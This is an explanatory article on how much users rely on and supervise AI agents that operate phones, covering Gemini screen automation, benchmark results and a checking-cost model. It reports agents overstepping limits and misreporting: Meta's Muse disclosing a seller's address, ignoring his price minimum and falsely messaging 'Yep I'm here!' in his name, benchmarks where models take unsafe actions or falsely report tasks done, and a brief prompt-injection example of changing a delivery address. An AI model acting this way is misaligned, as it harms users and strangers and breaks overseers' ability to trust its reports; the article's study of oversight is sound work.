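# How much users should rely on AI agents that operate their phones, and how well they watch them, when failures are rare but severe

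## Phone agents, their failures, and what calibrated reliance means

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a person's phone, either by tapping through apps as the owner would or by acting through accounts the owner has connected to it. Several large technology companies brought such agents to consumers in 2026, and people now use them to order food, sort email and look for cheaper internet plans. Most tasks go well and some go slightly wrong, but occasionally an agent makes a payment or discloses an address and nobody can undo it. The makers rely on owners to catch those cases by checking the cart or approving a message before it is sent. How well that works depends on how closely people check, which depends largely on how rarely there are errors to find.

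### One grocery order

Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini*, a sales page for its AI assistant, gives the example of ordering ingredients for a taco night for four. The phone's owner speaks or types the request, and Gemini may ask questions or propose a plan to confirm. It then opens the grocery app in a virtual phone environment, in effect a second screen running in the background on the same device, according to Google's help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*. The owner can watch it live or ignore it.

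Inside the app, the agent works in a loop. *UIAnchor* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual form. The agent reads the current screen as either a screenshot or the structured description that apps supply for accessibility tools. It identifies the things it could act on, such as a search box or a plus sign. It then chooses the next move toward completing the instruction and issues one low-level operation (a tap at a pair of coordinates, a swipe, or typed text). The phone shows a new screen and the loop repeats. In symbols, the instruction I and the screen Sₜ at step t yield an action Aₜ, which yields the screen Sₜ₊₁. For the tacos, the agent taps the search box, types "tortillas", chooses a packet, taps the plus sign, goes back, and repeats the process for the cheese.

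The agent then stops before payment. When 9to5Google had Gemini order a chicken sandwich through Uber Eats on a Samsung phone, Gemini filled the cart, sent a notification with a strong vibration and returned control of the app to the user before checkout. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) tried ordering groceries on Blinkit, an Indian delivery app. That took some back-and-forth, and Gemini likewise leaves the last page for the user to review and pay.

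Errands can also go wrong in this loop. If the agent taps the neighbouring product by mistake, it may carry on as if it had opened the right page. Zhou and colleagues describe long chains of failure that start with one such slip. They sorted the failures of two small open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and GUI-Owl-7B, using about 3,100 recorded runs. About 59% came from misreading the screen or acting on the wrong spot, and about 41% from losing track of the task across steps, for instance by planning badly or opening the wrong app. The large commercial models behind the products of late 2026 may well fail in a different mix, but they too need very high accuracy at each step to complete long errands reliably. If an errand takes 25 steps, one uncorrected wrong step spoils it, and errors are independent, an agent has to get 99.92% of its steps right for 98% of its errands to succeed.

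Most mistakes by phone agents do little harm. Google warns that Gemini may add the wrong quantity to a cart or forget an item, which a user who notices can fix in a minute. Google also warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission, which is more serious. A failure is severe when its harm is large or irreversible, and intermittent when it happens rarely and unpredictably in a system that otherwise works. Phone agents are hard to oversee because their failures can be both severe and intermittent.

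### Tapping through apps and acting through accounts

An agent with access to a connected account can send its request straight to the service's software without opening the app. Gemini uses such a connection where one exists and otherwise taps through the app. According to Anthropic's documentation for its AI model Claude on the Mac, quoted by VentureBeat, fetching messages through a connection to the chat service Slack takes seconds, while finding them through the screen takes much longer and is "more error-prone". That evidence comes from a desktop computer, and experience on the phone is more mixed. Singh found that Gemini handled Google's own connected services perfectly, but that having it tap through other companies' apps was less frustrating than using their connectors.

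The two methods differ in what the owner can see as well as in speed. When an agent taps through an app, the owner can follow its actions on ordinary screens. A request through a connected account has no such screens, so the owner sees only what the agent's maker decides to display. The connection also tends to remain after the task is done. An owner who lets an agent send email without asking again has given it a standing permission that covers every later message.

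The main products at the start of December 2026 mix these routes. Google's Gemini taps through apps on the Pixel 10, the Pixel 11 and some recent Samsung phones. It also has a cloud-based side for email and documents, called Gemini Spark in Grush's *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026* (2026). Muse, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), runs on a computer in the cloud with its own browser, uses the apps a person connects, and asks before it sends an email or buys anything. OpenAI's dots take on continuing chores, such as watching an internet bill for an unexpected rise, and became available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Claude Duet, which Anthropic (2026) opened to paying subscribers as a research preview on 21 October, also works from the cloud and, by Grush's account, interrupts its user only to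 confirm sensitive steps, such as signing a document. Apple's Siri AI acts through App Intents, which developers use to make their apps' functions available to the assistant. It was still in developer preview in November, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems* (2026), and its next large step is expected in spring 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026).

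### Trust, reliance and calibration

Radochia (2026), in *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, let Muse scan incoming email and plan a drive to Florida, including hotels, and spent a few dollars on eBay at its suggestion. But Radochia "wouldn't quite trust Muse yet" to book the hotels, and Muse's part ended at the reservation pages. In ordinary speech, as here, "trust" covers both what the reviewer thought of the agent and what the reviewer let it do.

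Research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories distinguishes trust from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which for a phone agent means what the user delegates and what they let pass unchecked. The paper connects the two through a chain from social psychology: beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances get in the way, as when an operator trusts the automation but has no time to switch it on, or finds that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A phone user may also rely on an agent more than they trust it, for example by approving an order despite misgivings because their bus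 has arrived.

So a questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of how well people check automation. Lee and See cite a simulated flight experiment in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught only 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect from their scores.

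In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse of automation as overreliance, where people fail to monitor it properly or let it bias their decisions. They defined disuse as the neglect of automation that would have helped, which they attributed largely to false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for designers automating a function without due regard for how people will perform the tasks that remain. Watching a competent machine for rare mistakes is arguably one of those tasks.

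Calibration is the match between trust and capability. People overtrust a machine when their trust exceeds what it can do, and distrust it when their trust falls short. Lee and See add two refinements that matter for an agent that does many jobs. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, so a user who trusts an excellent agent and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. Radochia's trust was specific, high for searching and low for booking. Somebody who concludes from fifty good grocery orders that the agent can also negotiate the sale of a car is trusting it with one function on evidence from another.

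Even a user whose trust perfectly matches an agent's reliability must still decide how much to check, because that also depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent gets 998 of 1,000 actions right, whether it is adding songs to a playlist or sending money. The same degree of trust is justified in both tasks, but the user should rely on the agent less when it sends money, because an error would do more harm. Calibrated reliance therefore means relying on an agent only as much as its reliability on the task and the potential harm from an error justify.

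### A thousand errands

Measuring reliance requires counting the agent's correct and wrong actions separately. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong actions that the user accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of correct actions that the user refuses or redoes.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 errands run by a phone agent, 20 go wrong, 2 of them severely. The user can approve or refuse each errand before it takes effect. Here are three invented users.

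| User | Wrong errands accepted (of 20) | Correct errands refused (of 980) | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Looks at each errand | 5 | 30 | 25% | 3.1% | 96.5% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 980 | 0% | 100% | 2% |

The user who approves everything is right 98% of the time but catches none of the agent's 20 wrong errands. The user who checks stops 15 of them, yet scores lower on overall accuracy because of 30 needless refusals. Those refusals matter, and if all the agent's mistakes were minor, the user who approves everything might be better off. Overall accuracy can't show which user does better, because it counts needlessly refusing a carton of milk and accepting a $300 mistake as one error each.

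The overreliance rate can hide severe failures when they are a small part of the total. A user who stops 18 of 20 wrong errands has a rate of only 10%, but may have missed the two severe ones. A more useful figure is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the user stops when there is a chance to do so. With only two severe errands, the catch rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a study of severe failures needs either a very large number of errands or failures that the experimenter plants.

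The 2% in the example is invented and may be optimistic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款* (2026), relays a TechCrunch report on ShellBench, a test of everyday agents that draws on more than 10 million anonymised real interactions. The most advanced models failed more than a third of the time. That figure doesn't give the rate of severe failures, because some failures, such as giving up halfway, may do no harm. If ordinary failures are common and severe ones are rare, owners get plenty of practice at noticing mistakes like the wrong tortillas but hardly any at noticing a payment to the wrong person.

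### When a check pays

Checking takes time, and nobody should check everything. Let p be the chance that an errand ends in a severe failure, L the loss if it does, d the catch rate, and c the cost of the check. On average a check saves d × p × L, so it pays when

d × p × L > c.

In the example, p is 2 in 1,000. If a severe failure costs $300, a perfect check (d = 1) saves 0.002 × $300, or 60 cents per errand. For somebody who values their time at $20 an hour, that is worth 108 seconds. A check that catches half of the severe failures saves 30 cents, which is worth 54 seconds.

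With sums this small, short checks in the right place make more sense than long ones. Ten seconds with the checkout page cost this person 5.6 cents, which is worthwhile if the check catches at least one severe failure in ten. Watching the whole errand is harder to justify. At two seconds a step, roughly the pace Zhou and colleagues report for their own agent, 25 steps take 50 seconds and cost 28 cents. For someone who already looks at the checkout page, watching every step would have to raise the catch rate by another 46 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the worst possible outcome is losing an $8 order, p × L is 1.6 cents, which justifies less than three seconds of attention.

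The rule covers only severe failures, but it can easily be extended to milder ones. If 1,000 errands produce 18 small errors that cost $5 each, a perfect check is worth another 9 cents per errand. The term c should also include the cost of placing correct orders again after a nervous checker refuses them.

As agents improve, p falls, and so does the value of a check. If severe failures drop to 2 in 100,000, a perfect check on the $300 errand is worth six-tenths of a cent, or about one second of the user's time. Complacency means checking less than the failures warrant, so a user who checks less often as the agent improves is not necessarily complacent. Yet a million such users, each with one errand a day, would still suffer 20 severe failures a day, and by this rule hardly any of them would have had a reason to check. Makers therefore have a reason to build protection that does not depend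 on the user's attention, at least for actions nobody can undo.

The rule also assumes that the person who does the checking bears the loss. A message that discloses a friend's illness harms the friend. One can add the friend's loss to L, but the user deciding whether to check may leave it out. Other losses have no obvious price, such as a stranger learning a home address or the deletion of the only photographs of someone who has died. Any dollar figure for these is a guess, and that guess determines the rule's answer. Averages also mislead when large sums of money are at stake. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $60,000 has the same expected cost as the $300 example, but a household with $2,000 in the bank has good reason to treat the two differently.

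The user also does not know p. Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in automation: its performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. The user of a phone agent sees mainly its performance, which is weak evidence about rare events. At 2 severe failures per 1,000 errands, a user has an 82% chance of encountering none in 100 errands. Even 300 errands without a severe failure are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of nearly 1 in 100, about five times the rate in the example. The user is no better informed about d, because overlooked failures are hard to count.

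The probability of failure, p, is not constant either. Google warns of prompt injection, in which a web page, an email or an app's content contains instructions that the owner may not see and the agent may follow, such as an instruction to change the delivery address. These failures happen when an attacker arranges them, so a long run of good grocery orders doesn't help predict when one will occur.

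## Google's Gemini screen automation: what the user is asked to do

Google calls the part of Gemini that taps through apps "screen automation". *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (Google, 2026) announced it in February as a beta for the Pixel 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S26, at first limited to the United States and Korea and to selected food, grocery and ride apps. By July it worked in more than 40 apps, according to *3 Google updates from Galaxy Unpacked 2026* (Shroff, 2026). The Pixel 11 and Samsung's new folding phones received it over the summer. On 10 November Google extended the beta to the UK, India and Japan, according to *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026). That month's update also gave the whole Pixel 10 line automations that the Pixel 11 already had, according to *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with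 November Pixel Drop* (Keverenge, 2026).

### Groceries for somebody's mother

The June 2026 version of Google's help page gives "Order groceries to my mom's house" as a sample request and explains what Google asks users to do for such a task.

The owner first has to let the Google app read and operate the screens of other apps. The settings offer "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". Singh, who tried the feature on a Pixel 10 in late November, found no setting to turn it on and had to approve a small pop-up for each new app. "Always allow" is a standing permission that the owner grants before there is a cart to review.

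Gemini may then ask for missing details and show a plan, which the owner confirms or corrects by typing. A mistake, such as the wrong address for the mother, is easiest to correct at this point. Once the shopping starts, Gemini continues in the background even if the owner closes the chat. The owner can tap "View progress" to watch, "Take control" to do a step by hand, or "Stop task". A notification chip stays at the top of the screen while Gemini works, and the owner can't dismiss it, according to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*.

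Gemini "aims to ask" for confirmation before it changes a delivery address or sends a message, for instance to a driver. It may also pause and ask the user to take control when an app requires a password, payment details, a sign-in or a new account, or to finalise a transaction. Google tells users not to type passwords or card numbers into the chat, and to avoid screen automation for emergencies and for tasks involving sensitive information.

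When the cart is ready, the owner reviews the order and places it. One delivery could involve six requests to the owner: the permission, a question about details, the plan, the address, the sign-in and the order itself. Many errands need far fewer. In Android Central's *Holy crap! The Galaxy S26 Ultra just ordered dinner and tea*, the reviewer only had to hit "Confirm".

### What the checkout page can reveal

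Google lists mistakes Gemini might make and actions a prompt injection might cause. The owner's review at checkout could stop some of these, but others would already have happened by then.

| Failure Google warns of | What a careful look at checkout can do |
|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | Reveal it, since the number stands beside the product |
| Wrong item | Reveal it, if the owner reads the product names |
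| Forgotten item | Reveal it, if the owner remembers what should be there |
| Changed delivery address | Reveal it, if the page displays the address and the owner reads that too |
| Message sent through an app's chat | Nothing, because the recipient already has it |
| Purchase completed without permission | Nothing, because the purchase came first |
| Task reported as done when it isn't | Nothing, if the report gives the owner no reason to look |

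Gemini may also hand over a step that it could have done itself, which wastes the owner's time but does no other harm.

Only a confirmation before sending, or a user who happens to be watching, can stop a message. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint after a payment or a delivered message "records consent too late". They would put checkpoints before actions that are hard to reverse or affect other people, and warn that constant approval requests produce fatigue and superficial consent.

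False reports of completion pose a different problem because the owner may not notice them. Suppose the owner asks Gemini to cancel next week's grocery delivery and Gemini wrongly reports that it has done so. This task has no checkout page, and the owner has no particular reason to open the shop's app, so they may discover the error only when the groceries arrive.

### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

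Google tells users that they are "responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes and unexpected purchases. The same phrase appears in Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, which covers its browser agent. Google also calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk", and asks users to watch more closely when a task is important or a mistake could be a problem.

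Google's advertising, however, encourages users to do other things while Gemini works. In February, Google promised that Gemini would work in the background, "leaving you free to keep using your phone". In May, Brooks (2026) wrote in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* that Gemini handles the logistics "while you stay in the moment". In July, Shroff told Samsung owners that they could close their phones and "let Gemini run in the background". The February and July announcements both include the footnote "Supervise closely, interrupt when needed."

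Users can't closely supervise a task while their phone is closed, and those who do supervise give up most of the agent's benefit. In Tom's Guide's *I just asked Gemini on the Galaxy S26 to order Dunkin' Donuts*, Gemini took about 2.5 minutes to order a coffee and a doughnut exactly as asked. The reviewer estimated that ordering by hand would have taken less than 30 seconds, so watching the whole task would take at least five times as long as placing the order oneself.

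The checking rule leads to the same conclusion. At $20 an hour, 2.5 minutes of watching cost 83 cents, more than the 60 cents that a perfect check saves in the $300 example. An owner who glances at the live view occasionally spends less time but has little chance of stopping a bad tap. At two seconds a step, the owner hardly has time to read a message before the agent sends it.

On a more charitable reading, Google may be advising owners to read every checkout page but watch Gemini work only when an errand matters, which a coffee order doesn't. That is close to what the checking rule recommends, and it is a sensible way to deal with wrong quantities. It doesn't help much when Gemini sends a message or makes a purchase that it should have asked about, because the owner would have to be looking during the right few seconds and can't know when they will come. Under Google's division of duty,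 the owner bears the loss from those errors but has very little opportunity to prevent them.

Shi and DiFranzo call the general problem the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent becomes more useful as people stop inspecting its steps, so accountability has to depend more on permissions, checkpoints, records and ways to repair mistakes. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly covered the agent's access to tools and 37 covered monitoring records, but only 6 made clear where the checkpoints were and only 2 how to recover from a wrong action, such as a mistaken payment, which a record alone can't reverse. They chose documents rich in technical detail and looked only at public ones, so companies may have controls that the audit could not find.

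### Protections that work without attention

Google limits what Gemini can do in addition to relying on monitoring. According to Google, Gemini starts an errand only on the owner's command and can enter only the apps the owner allows, with no access to the rest of the device. Google also chooses which apps are available. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes the initial selection as food delivery, groceries and rides, where an ordinary mistake usually costs little. The July expansion added travel experiences and event tickets, where a wrong date can cost much more.

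Leaving the final payment to the owner is probably the best of these protections. If the owner forgets about the errand, the groceries may sit in the cart and dinner may be late, but the shop charges nothing. The protection fails if the owner taps the button without reading the page, or if Gemini makes the payment without handing over to the owner.

Google's own accounts differ on whether Gemini can make a purchase without the user's confirmation. On its sales page, Google promises that Gemini "never spends your money or finalizes a booking" before the user reviews the details and confirms. On its help page, Google lists a purchase without permission among the possible mistakes. The sales page probably describes the intended design, and the help page how it can fail. If Gemini has to recognise a payment screen before it hands control to the user, it could misread a button and complete the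 purchase. Google would come much closer to justifying "never" if the phone's software blocked unconfirmed purchases in a way the AI model could not override. Google's more careful wording, that Gemini is "designed to require" confirmation and "may pause", does not promise such a block.

Software can also take over some of the checking. *Coati* (2026) describes a research phone agent that runs a check before it presses buttons such as "submit", "send" and "pay". A fast AI model checks whether the screenshot shows every value the task requires. If the user wanted three copies and the form doesn't show that number, the agent escalates the step and names the missing value. This could catch a wrong quantity even when the user is asleep, but by design a failed check does not block the action.

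Google planned to show in Android's Privacy Dashboard which AI assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. This could help users discover afterwards that an agent had done a task they never requested. It would be less useful for finding out what the agent did inside a shopping app they had told it to use.

### How often phone agents fail

The published hands-on tests are encouraging but cover very few tasks. Gemini got the doughnut order right, and Singh's errands also worked out, but even five correct orders in a row would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 45%.

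*PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked agents on 124 tasks, ranging from changing phone settings to carrying information from one app to another. It checked the outcome of each task, such as whether an email had gone to the right recipient. The paper's own best set-up, which could use commands and connected tools as well as taps, passed 75.0% of the tasks, while the strongest competing set-up passed 62.1%. These pass rates do not distinguish harmless failures from severe ones.

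Real phones may be harder still for agents because they are full of personal content. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) tested six open models on screens recorded from people's own phones, where this content could interfere with the choice of action. In one case, the user wanted to see new messages in a group chat, but the agent overlooked the unread chat on the screen. People also give faulty instructions. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) found that agents that do well on feasible tasks often carry on blindly when an instruction contradicts itself or what is on the screen.

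*Claim Laundering* (2026) measured false completion in 24 simulated phone tasks, each run 30 times with a record of past actions that could wrongly list a failed action as successful. The agent stopped too early in 13.9% of the 720 trials. Adding a check on the evidence for stopping reduced the figure to 8.6%. The simulator was much simpler than a phone and produced false records by design, so neither percentage is an estimate for Gemini. But the improvement suggests that makers can reduce false reports of completion without asking more of users.

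In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 700 dangerous moments drawn from recordings of people carrying out realistic tasks in more than 130 Chinese apps. In 360 of these, a wrong action would have destructive or irreversible financial or social consequences. Each model received the instruction, the recent steps and the current screen, and had to choose the next action. In one case, a user has asked for a song and the app demands a paid subscription before the download. Stopping to ask the user counts as safe, and tapping "subscribe" counts as unsafe. Going to another page also avoids the charge but counts as neither.

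The researchers could score 684 of the moments automatically. In 216 of those, the agent should have asked the user before going ahead.

| Model | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Unsafe when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 23.6% |
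| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 0.0% |

Gemini took the unsafe action in 19 of the 216 cases where it should have asked the user first. Reading confirmation prompts carefully doesn't help in those 19 cases, because no prompt appears. Some of the other cases involved an app's request for an unnecessary permission, which an agent can grant in the owner's place. AutoGLM, a small model, did slightly less harm than Gemini, but mostly because it was unable to do anything relevant, so that safety would disappear if the model became more capable.

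Tang and colleagues also compared eight models' safety with their skill at everyday phone tasks. Skill correlated strongly (0.91) with the ability to take any relevant action at a dangerous moment, but only weakly (0.24) with choosing the safe action when the model did act. Eight models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but if the pattern holds, an owner who has seen Gemini fill fifty carts correctly has learned little about whether it would ask before starting a subscription.

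The 10.4% figure comes from moments selected because they were dangerous, so it should not be read as the share of Gemini errands that end badly. The models were also tested without the safeguards of Google's product and asked for only a single next action, so they had no chance to recover from a mistake. The results also depended on language. On a subset of 200 moments, translating the instruction into English while leaving the screens in Chinese raised Gemini's unsafe share from 7.5% to 20.5%. The tests date from May 2026, and newer models may behave better.

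To convert such a result into a rate per errand, we need to know how often errands reach a dangerous moment. Suppose one errand in 50 reaches a point where the agent should ask, and the agent wrongly goes ahead in 8.8% of those cases. Before any further safeguard, it would take 1.8 unsafe actions per 1,000 errands. If every errand reached such a point, it would take 88. Some of those actions would be reversible, so the rate of severe failures would be lower by an unknown amount. There is no public figure for how often phone agents fail severely in real use, so neither the owner nor an outside researcher can put a measured p into the checking rule.

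### The Doubao phone

In China, other companies imposed a limit that did not depend on the user's attention. On 1 December 2025 ByteDance launched the Nubia M153, a phone it developed with the manufacturer ZTE that came with ByteDance's Doubao assistant preinstalled. In the demonstration described in Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2025), the assistant compared prices across rival shopping apps and booked restaurants. The phone cost 3,499 yuan (around $500) and sold out.

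Within days, several of China's biggest apps blocked ByteDance's Doubao agent. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and payment app Alipay blocked it, and that the messaging app WeChat followed, saying that the phone triggered its high-risk security controls. Banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's, which created openings for fraud. ByteDance disabled Doubao's ability to operate WeChat and later limited what it could do in financial and gaming apps, according to Caixin Global's digest of the affair.

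An agent that can't operate a banking app can't send money to the wrong person through it, even if its owner isn't watching. In the checking rule, this restriction lowers p, the chance of a severe failure, whereas monitoring can only raise d, the chance of catching one. But the restriction also prevents the agent from doing errands it would have done correctly.

The companies that blocked Doubao also had a business to protect. Defenders of the phone dismissed the security concerns as part of a fight over users and data, and Sacks quotes a Beijing professor, Sang Jitao, who said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". The companies may well have been protecting both security and their business. The possible loss easily justifies blocking a bank transfer, but it is harder to see what severe failure Taobao prevented by stopping the agent from comparing prices for something like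 a kettle.

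## Meta's Muse and the sale its user did not know about

Taobao and WeChat belong to ByteDance's rivals, which could shut its agent out. Meta, by contrast, owns both the agent Muse and Facebook Marketplace, where people sell used goods to strangers nearby. It launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Less than three weeks later, Muse arranged the sale of a man's keyboard and sent the buyer to his home without his knowledge.

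### One evening in Toronto

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, had listed an MX Keys Mini keyboard on Marketplace. In late September he let Muse deal with the buyers, partly to avoid haggling and partly as an experiment. He told the Associated Press that he went into it "like a guinea pig" (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*).

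Muse negotiated with a buyer and accepted what Robb later called a "lowball price". When the buyer asked for the address, Muse gave him Robb's and agreed to a pickup. The buyer then drove for half an hour, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*.

This account of what happened next comes mostly from a message that Muse sent Robb late that night. Robb posted a screenshot of the message, and *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) summarises it. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm and wrote several times, but nobody came down. At 9:27 Muse answered from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not there. The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating. Before telling Robb any of this, Muse also apologised to the buyer in his name and offered to try again another day.

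Agents can be wrong about what they did, so the exact times are less certain than the visit itself. Robb and the buyer later made amends, and Robb's building has security, so the harm turned out to be small, although the disclosure of the address can't be undone. Robb said it could have been much worse if the stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

### What Robb allowed and what he expected

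When Robb first let Muse into his Marketplace profile, he chose "always allow", which gave it standing permission to write to buyers. He had also put his pickup address there, as part of a template for Muse's replies to prospective buyers, according to the updated version of the Associated Press story on the Utah news site KSL. He says he still expected Muse to check with him before it disclosed the address or accepted an offer.

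In Meta's first public response, David Singleton, who works on Muse, said he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in earlier similar cases Meta had consistently found that Muse "was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was there. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out at the time that the screenshots could not show whether Muse had overstepped a permission or used one it already had.

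By mid-October, Robb had learned from Meta that the permissions he granted at the start covered disclosing his address. That doesn't settle whether they also allowed Muse to accept a low offer, and it doesn't excuse the message at 9:27, which was false regardless of what Robb had permitted.

Robb had set a minimum price for another item he was selling, and Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged this error to Grantham-Philips without further comment. Muse's handling of the address was within a permission that was broader than Robb realised, but here it ignored a limit he had set. A narrower permission would help with the address problem, but the pricing error calls for software that compares an offer with the minimum and blocks anything below it.

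Robb had reason to expect a further question. Meta had promised that Muse would ask before sending emails or making purchases, and says more generally that it checks with users before sensitive actions. A user who believes this will reasonably delegate more, expecting a later chance to refuse. If Muse never asks, the user has delegated more because of a safeguard that wasn't there.

### Standing permissions

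With a standing permission, the user decides at setup rather than when the agent acts. When Robb chose "always allow", there was no buyer, offer or time to consider yet, so he could judge whether he wanted help with Marketplace but hardly whether a particular man should come to his door at 9:15 p.m.

After one approval, the agent took a series of increasingly consequential actions. Telling a stranger that a keyboard is still for sale commits the seller to very little. Accepting a price commits him to a deal, sending the address tells the stranger where he lives, and agreeing to a pickup brings the stranger there. All of these are messages in the same chat. A permission defined by app or by type of action treats them alike, though the harm they could cause differs greatly.

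The harm also depends on what other information the agent has. Letting it answer buyers is fairly safe if it knows only the keyboard's condition and price. But if the user also gives it a template containing their home address, the same permission lets it give that address to anyone who asks. Each choice looks reasonable when the user makes it, and they may never see a screen that shows the two together.

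"Always allow" means different things in different products, which makes this harder. In Google's settings for Gemini, it lets the agent operate an app, but the owner is still meant to place the final order. In Robb's case, it evidently also covered what Muse told buyers. Someone used to Gemini's setting could easily misread Muse's, and Robb warned that others might misunderstand the extent of the access.

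There is still a good case for standing permissions. Suppose a seller has ten items listed, and each draws fifteen messages. Approving every reply at ten seconds each would take 25 minutes, or $8.33 of the seller's time at the $20 an hour used earlier, and the seller might as well write the replies. Wanting automatic replies was also reasonable. In March, Meta (2026) had announced AI tools that respond to buyers on Marketplace, where people in the United States and Canada post more than 3.5 million listings a day.

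Also in Meta's defence, a buyer collecting a keyboard needs an address at some point, and Robb had supplied one for that purpose. A human assistant with the same template might well have sent it, but would surely have told Robb that somebody was coming.

Withdrawing a standing permission stops later actions but does not undo earlier ones. Similarly, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that users can revoke an agent's access to data, but there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.

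### Where a question would have helped

Muse could have stopped to ask at several points in the sale, but the questions would not have been equally useful.

| What Muse did | Could Robb undo it? | What a useful question would have contained |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the buyer's first messages | Yes, by withdrawing the listing | No question needed |
| Accepted the offer | Mostly, by backing out at the risk of a bad rating | The offer, next to the asking price |
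| Sent the address | No | Who would get it, and that it was his home |
| Agreed to the pickup | Yes, until the buyer set off | The day and hour |
| Wrote that Robb was there | Partly, by correcting it | Whether he was in fact at home |

The best time to ask Robb for approval was just before Muse sent his address. By then, Muse could have put the whole arrangement into one question, such as "Accept $60 for the keyboard and send this buyer your home address, for pickup at 9:15 tonight?" (The price is invented.) Robb could have refused the price, the pickup time, or sharing his address. Asking only whether Muse could reply to the buyer would have been nearly useless, because Robb wanted Muse to reply to buyers.

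One such question per sale, at ten seconds each, would cost the seller with ten items 56 cents in all, compared with $8.33 for approving every message. If one pickup in 1,000 would otherwise go the way Robb's did, and the seller always catches the problem when asked, the question is worth asking as long as avoiding such an evening is worth more than about $56. Many people would value that at more, especially if they live alone.

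Asking the owner only helps if Muse treats no answer as a refusal. If Muse had asked and then gone ahead after ten minutes without an answer, an owner at the cinema would have been no better off. The buyer may find another keyboard while Muse waits, but losing a keyboard sale is a minor failure and can't justify disclosing an address.

A notice might have worked nearly as well for the visit, though not for the address. If Muse had told Robb in the afternoon that a buyer was coming at 9:15, he could have cancelled or arranged to be in. Notices don't delay the agent, but they protect only people who read them in time.

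At 9:27, Muse needed to find out whether Robb was at home, which no permission he had given in advance could establish. It should have asked him, and if he didn't answer, it should have told the buyer that it was an AI agent and could not reach the seller. The buyer, who had not agreed to any of Robb's settings, might then have left sooner.

Robb says he had no chance to stop the disclosure, so a study that measured catch rates from people's answers to prompts would leave out his case.

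### Messages on a Mac

A second complaint, at the end of September, concerned what Muse reads on a desktop computer. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including those from Apple's Messages app, without his permission. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone denied that this could have happened without consent. He wrote that the integration was "entirely opt-in" and required the user to enable both a Messages connector in Muse and Full Disk Access, an Apple security setting. Aten said he had granted neither.

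The developer Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested part of Meta's denial. Reece added code to a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's restrictive "sandbox", and tried to open the Messages database. The operating system blocked the attempt because the app lacked Full Disk Access. Reece then tried to go through Terminal, which might already have that access, and the Mac displayed a confirmation request that Aten would presumably have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably doesn't read the database without permission, and that Muse had made up its first explanation, about reading notifications.

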